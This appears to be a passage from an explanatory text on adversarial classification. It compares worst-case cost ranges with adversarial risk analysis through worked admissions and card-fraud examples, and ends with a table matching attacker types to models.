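where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. If d is 2, accuracy is 97.7% with the correct cost. It drops to 92.0% if e is 1 and to 57.9% if e is 3.

A small error in the estimated cost per unit of change matters most when that cost is low. An attacker with $500 can change a feature by 50 units at $10 each, or by about 53 at $9.50 each. At $1 each, the same 50-cent error doubles the possible change from 500 units to 1,000.

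One solution is to specify a range of plausible costs and choose the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over that range. The method repeatedly finds the cost that gives the current classifier the highest loss, then adjusts the classifier. This search is simpler for a linear classifier because the cost affects the loss only through one number, the largest amount by which a person can raise their score.

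If the school knows only that books cost between $10 and $20, it could set its threshold at 137. If books cost $10, it would wrongly admit families with 88 to 99 books, and if they cost $20, it would wrongly reject those with 100 to 112. It would misjudge at most 13 book counts, compared with 25 if it set the threshold at 149 and books cost $20. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the range wide enough to contain the true cost, but no wider than necessary.

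### Putting probabilities on the attacker

A defender who uses a range treats every value in it as equally important to guard against, even if some are very unlikely. Adversarial risk analysis uses probabilities instead. The defender treats the attacker's choice as random and works out its probability by modelling the attacker's decision.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, apply this to the problem that Dalvi and colleagues studied, without assuming that each side knows the other's costs and gains. Their method works as follows:

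1. The defender chooses probability distributions for the attacker's utilities, including the cost of each attack, and for the attacker's beliefs about which inputs the classifier will flag.
2. A program draws many possible attackers from these distributions and finds the best attack for each one.
3. The share of draws in which an attacker would turn x into x′ becomes the estimated probability of that change.
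4. When the classifier receives x′, it considers every original record that could have led to it, weighted by these probabilities, and chooses the label with the highest expected utility for the defender.

For a simplified version with the 1,000 payments of $60, suppose the bank doesn't know what share of the $60 a thief keeps after reselling the goods, but considers every share between 20% and 60% equally likely. The gain is then between $12 and $36. If thieves believe that an ordinary card will always get through, they will buy one whenever the gain is at least $20. This has a probability of 16/24, or two-thirds, so the bank expects 300 of the 450 thieves with suspicious cards to switch.

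| Assumption | Fraud among suspicious cards | Fraud among ordinary cards |
|---|---|---|
| No thief switches | 450 of 550 (82%) | 50 of 450 (11%) |
| Two-thirds switch | 150 of 250 (60%) | 350 of 750 (47%) |
| Every thief switches | 0 of 100 (0%) | 500 of 900 (56%) |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud is above 50%. Under its forecast, it should still refuse suspicious cards and accept ordinary ones, and can expect to judge 550 payments correctly. A bank that was certain every thief would switch would refuse ordinary cards and accept suspicious ones. If only two-thirds switched, it would judge 450 payments correctly. Its policy would also soon stop working, because thieves would stop buying ordinary cards once the bank began refusing them.

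The forecast is not a guarantee. If thieves keep 60% of the value, all of them will switch and the bank will accept 500 frauds. The bank also has to estimate the probabilities, and if it has little evidence about resale prices, its estimates may be guesses. Adversarial risk analysis seems most useful when the defender has some data on past attacks and can tolerate occasional losses. A worst-case estimate is safer when a single successful attack would be disastrous.

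### Choosing a model

The table lists when each attacker would attack and which quantities the defender has to estimate. For every attacker, the defender also needs a list of the features the attacker can change and the cost of each change.

| Attacker | Model | Other quantities to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteur, or a phisher with little time | Cost-bounded: m(x) ≤ ε | Budget in dollars, hours or effort |
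| Thief with ample cash who can test an attack before paying | Utility-bounded: m(x) ≤ g(x) − τ | Gain and margin |
| Small-time thief who avoids losses | Both limits on each attack | Gain and available cash |
| Thief with one cash budget for many attacks | Knapsack, or roughly a minimum rate of return | Gain from every target and total budget |
| Thief who can make only a few attacks | Utility-bounded, with the profit on the last target chosen as the margin | Gain from every target and number of attacks |
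| Thief who pays before knowing the outcome | p·g − c − (1 − p)L ≥ τ | Gain, margin, chance of success and penalty |
| Attacker with a large set-up cost | Total profit at least K, then breakeven on each attack | Gain, set-up cost and number of attacks before the defence changes |
| Applicants, honest and dishonest, who all respond | Smallest worst-case loss over a range of costs | Value of acceptance, and the lowest and highest plausible costs |
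| Attacker whose aims are uncertain | Adversarial risk analysis | Probabilities for the attacker's costs, gains and beliefs |
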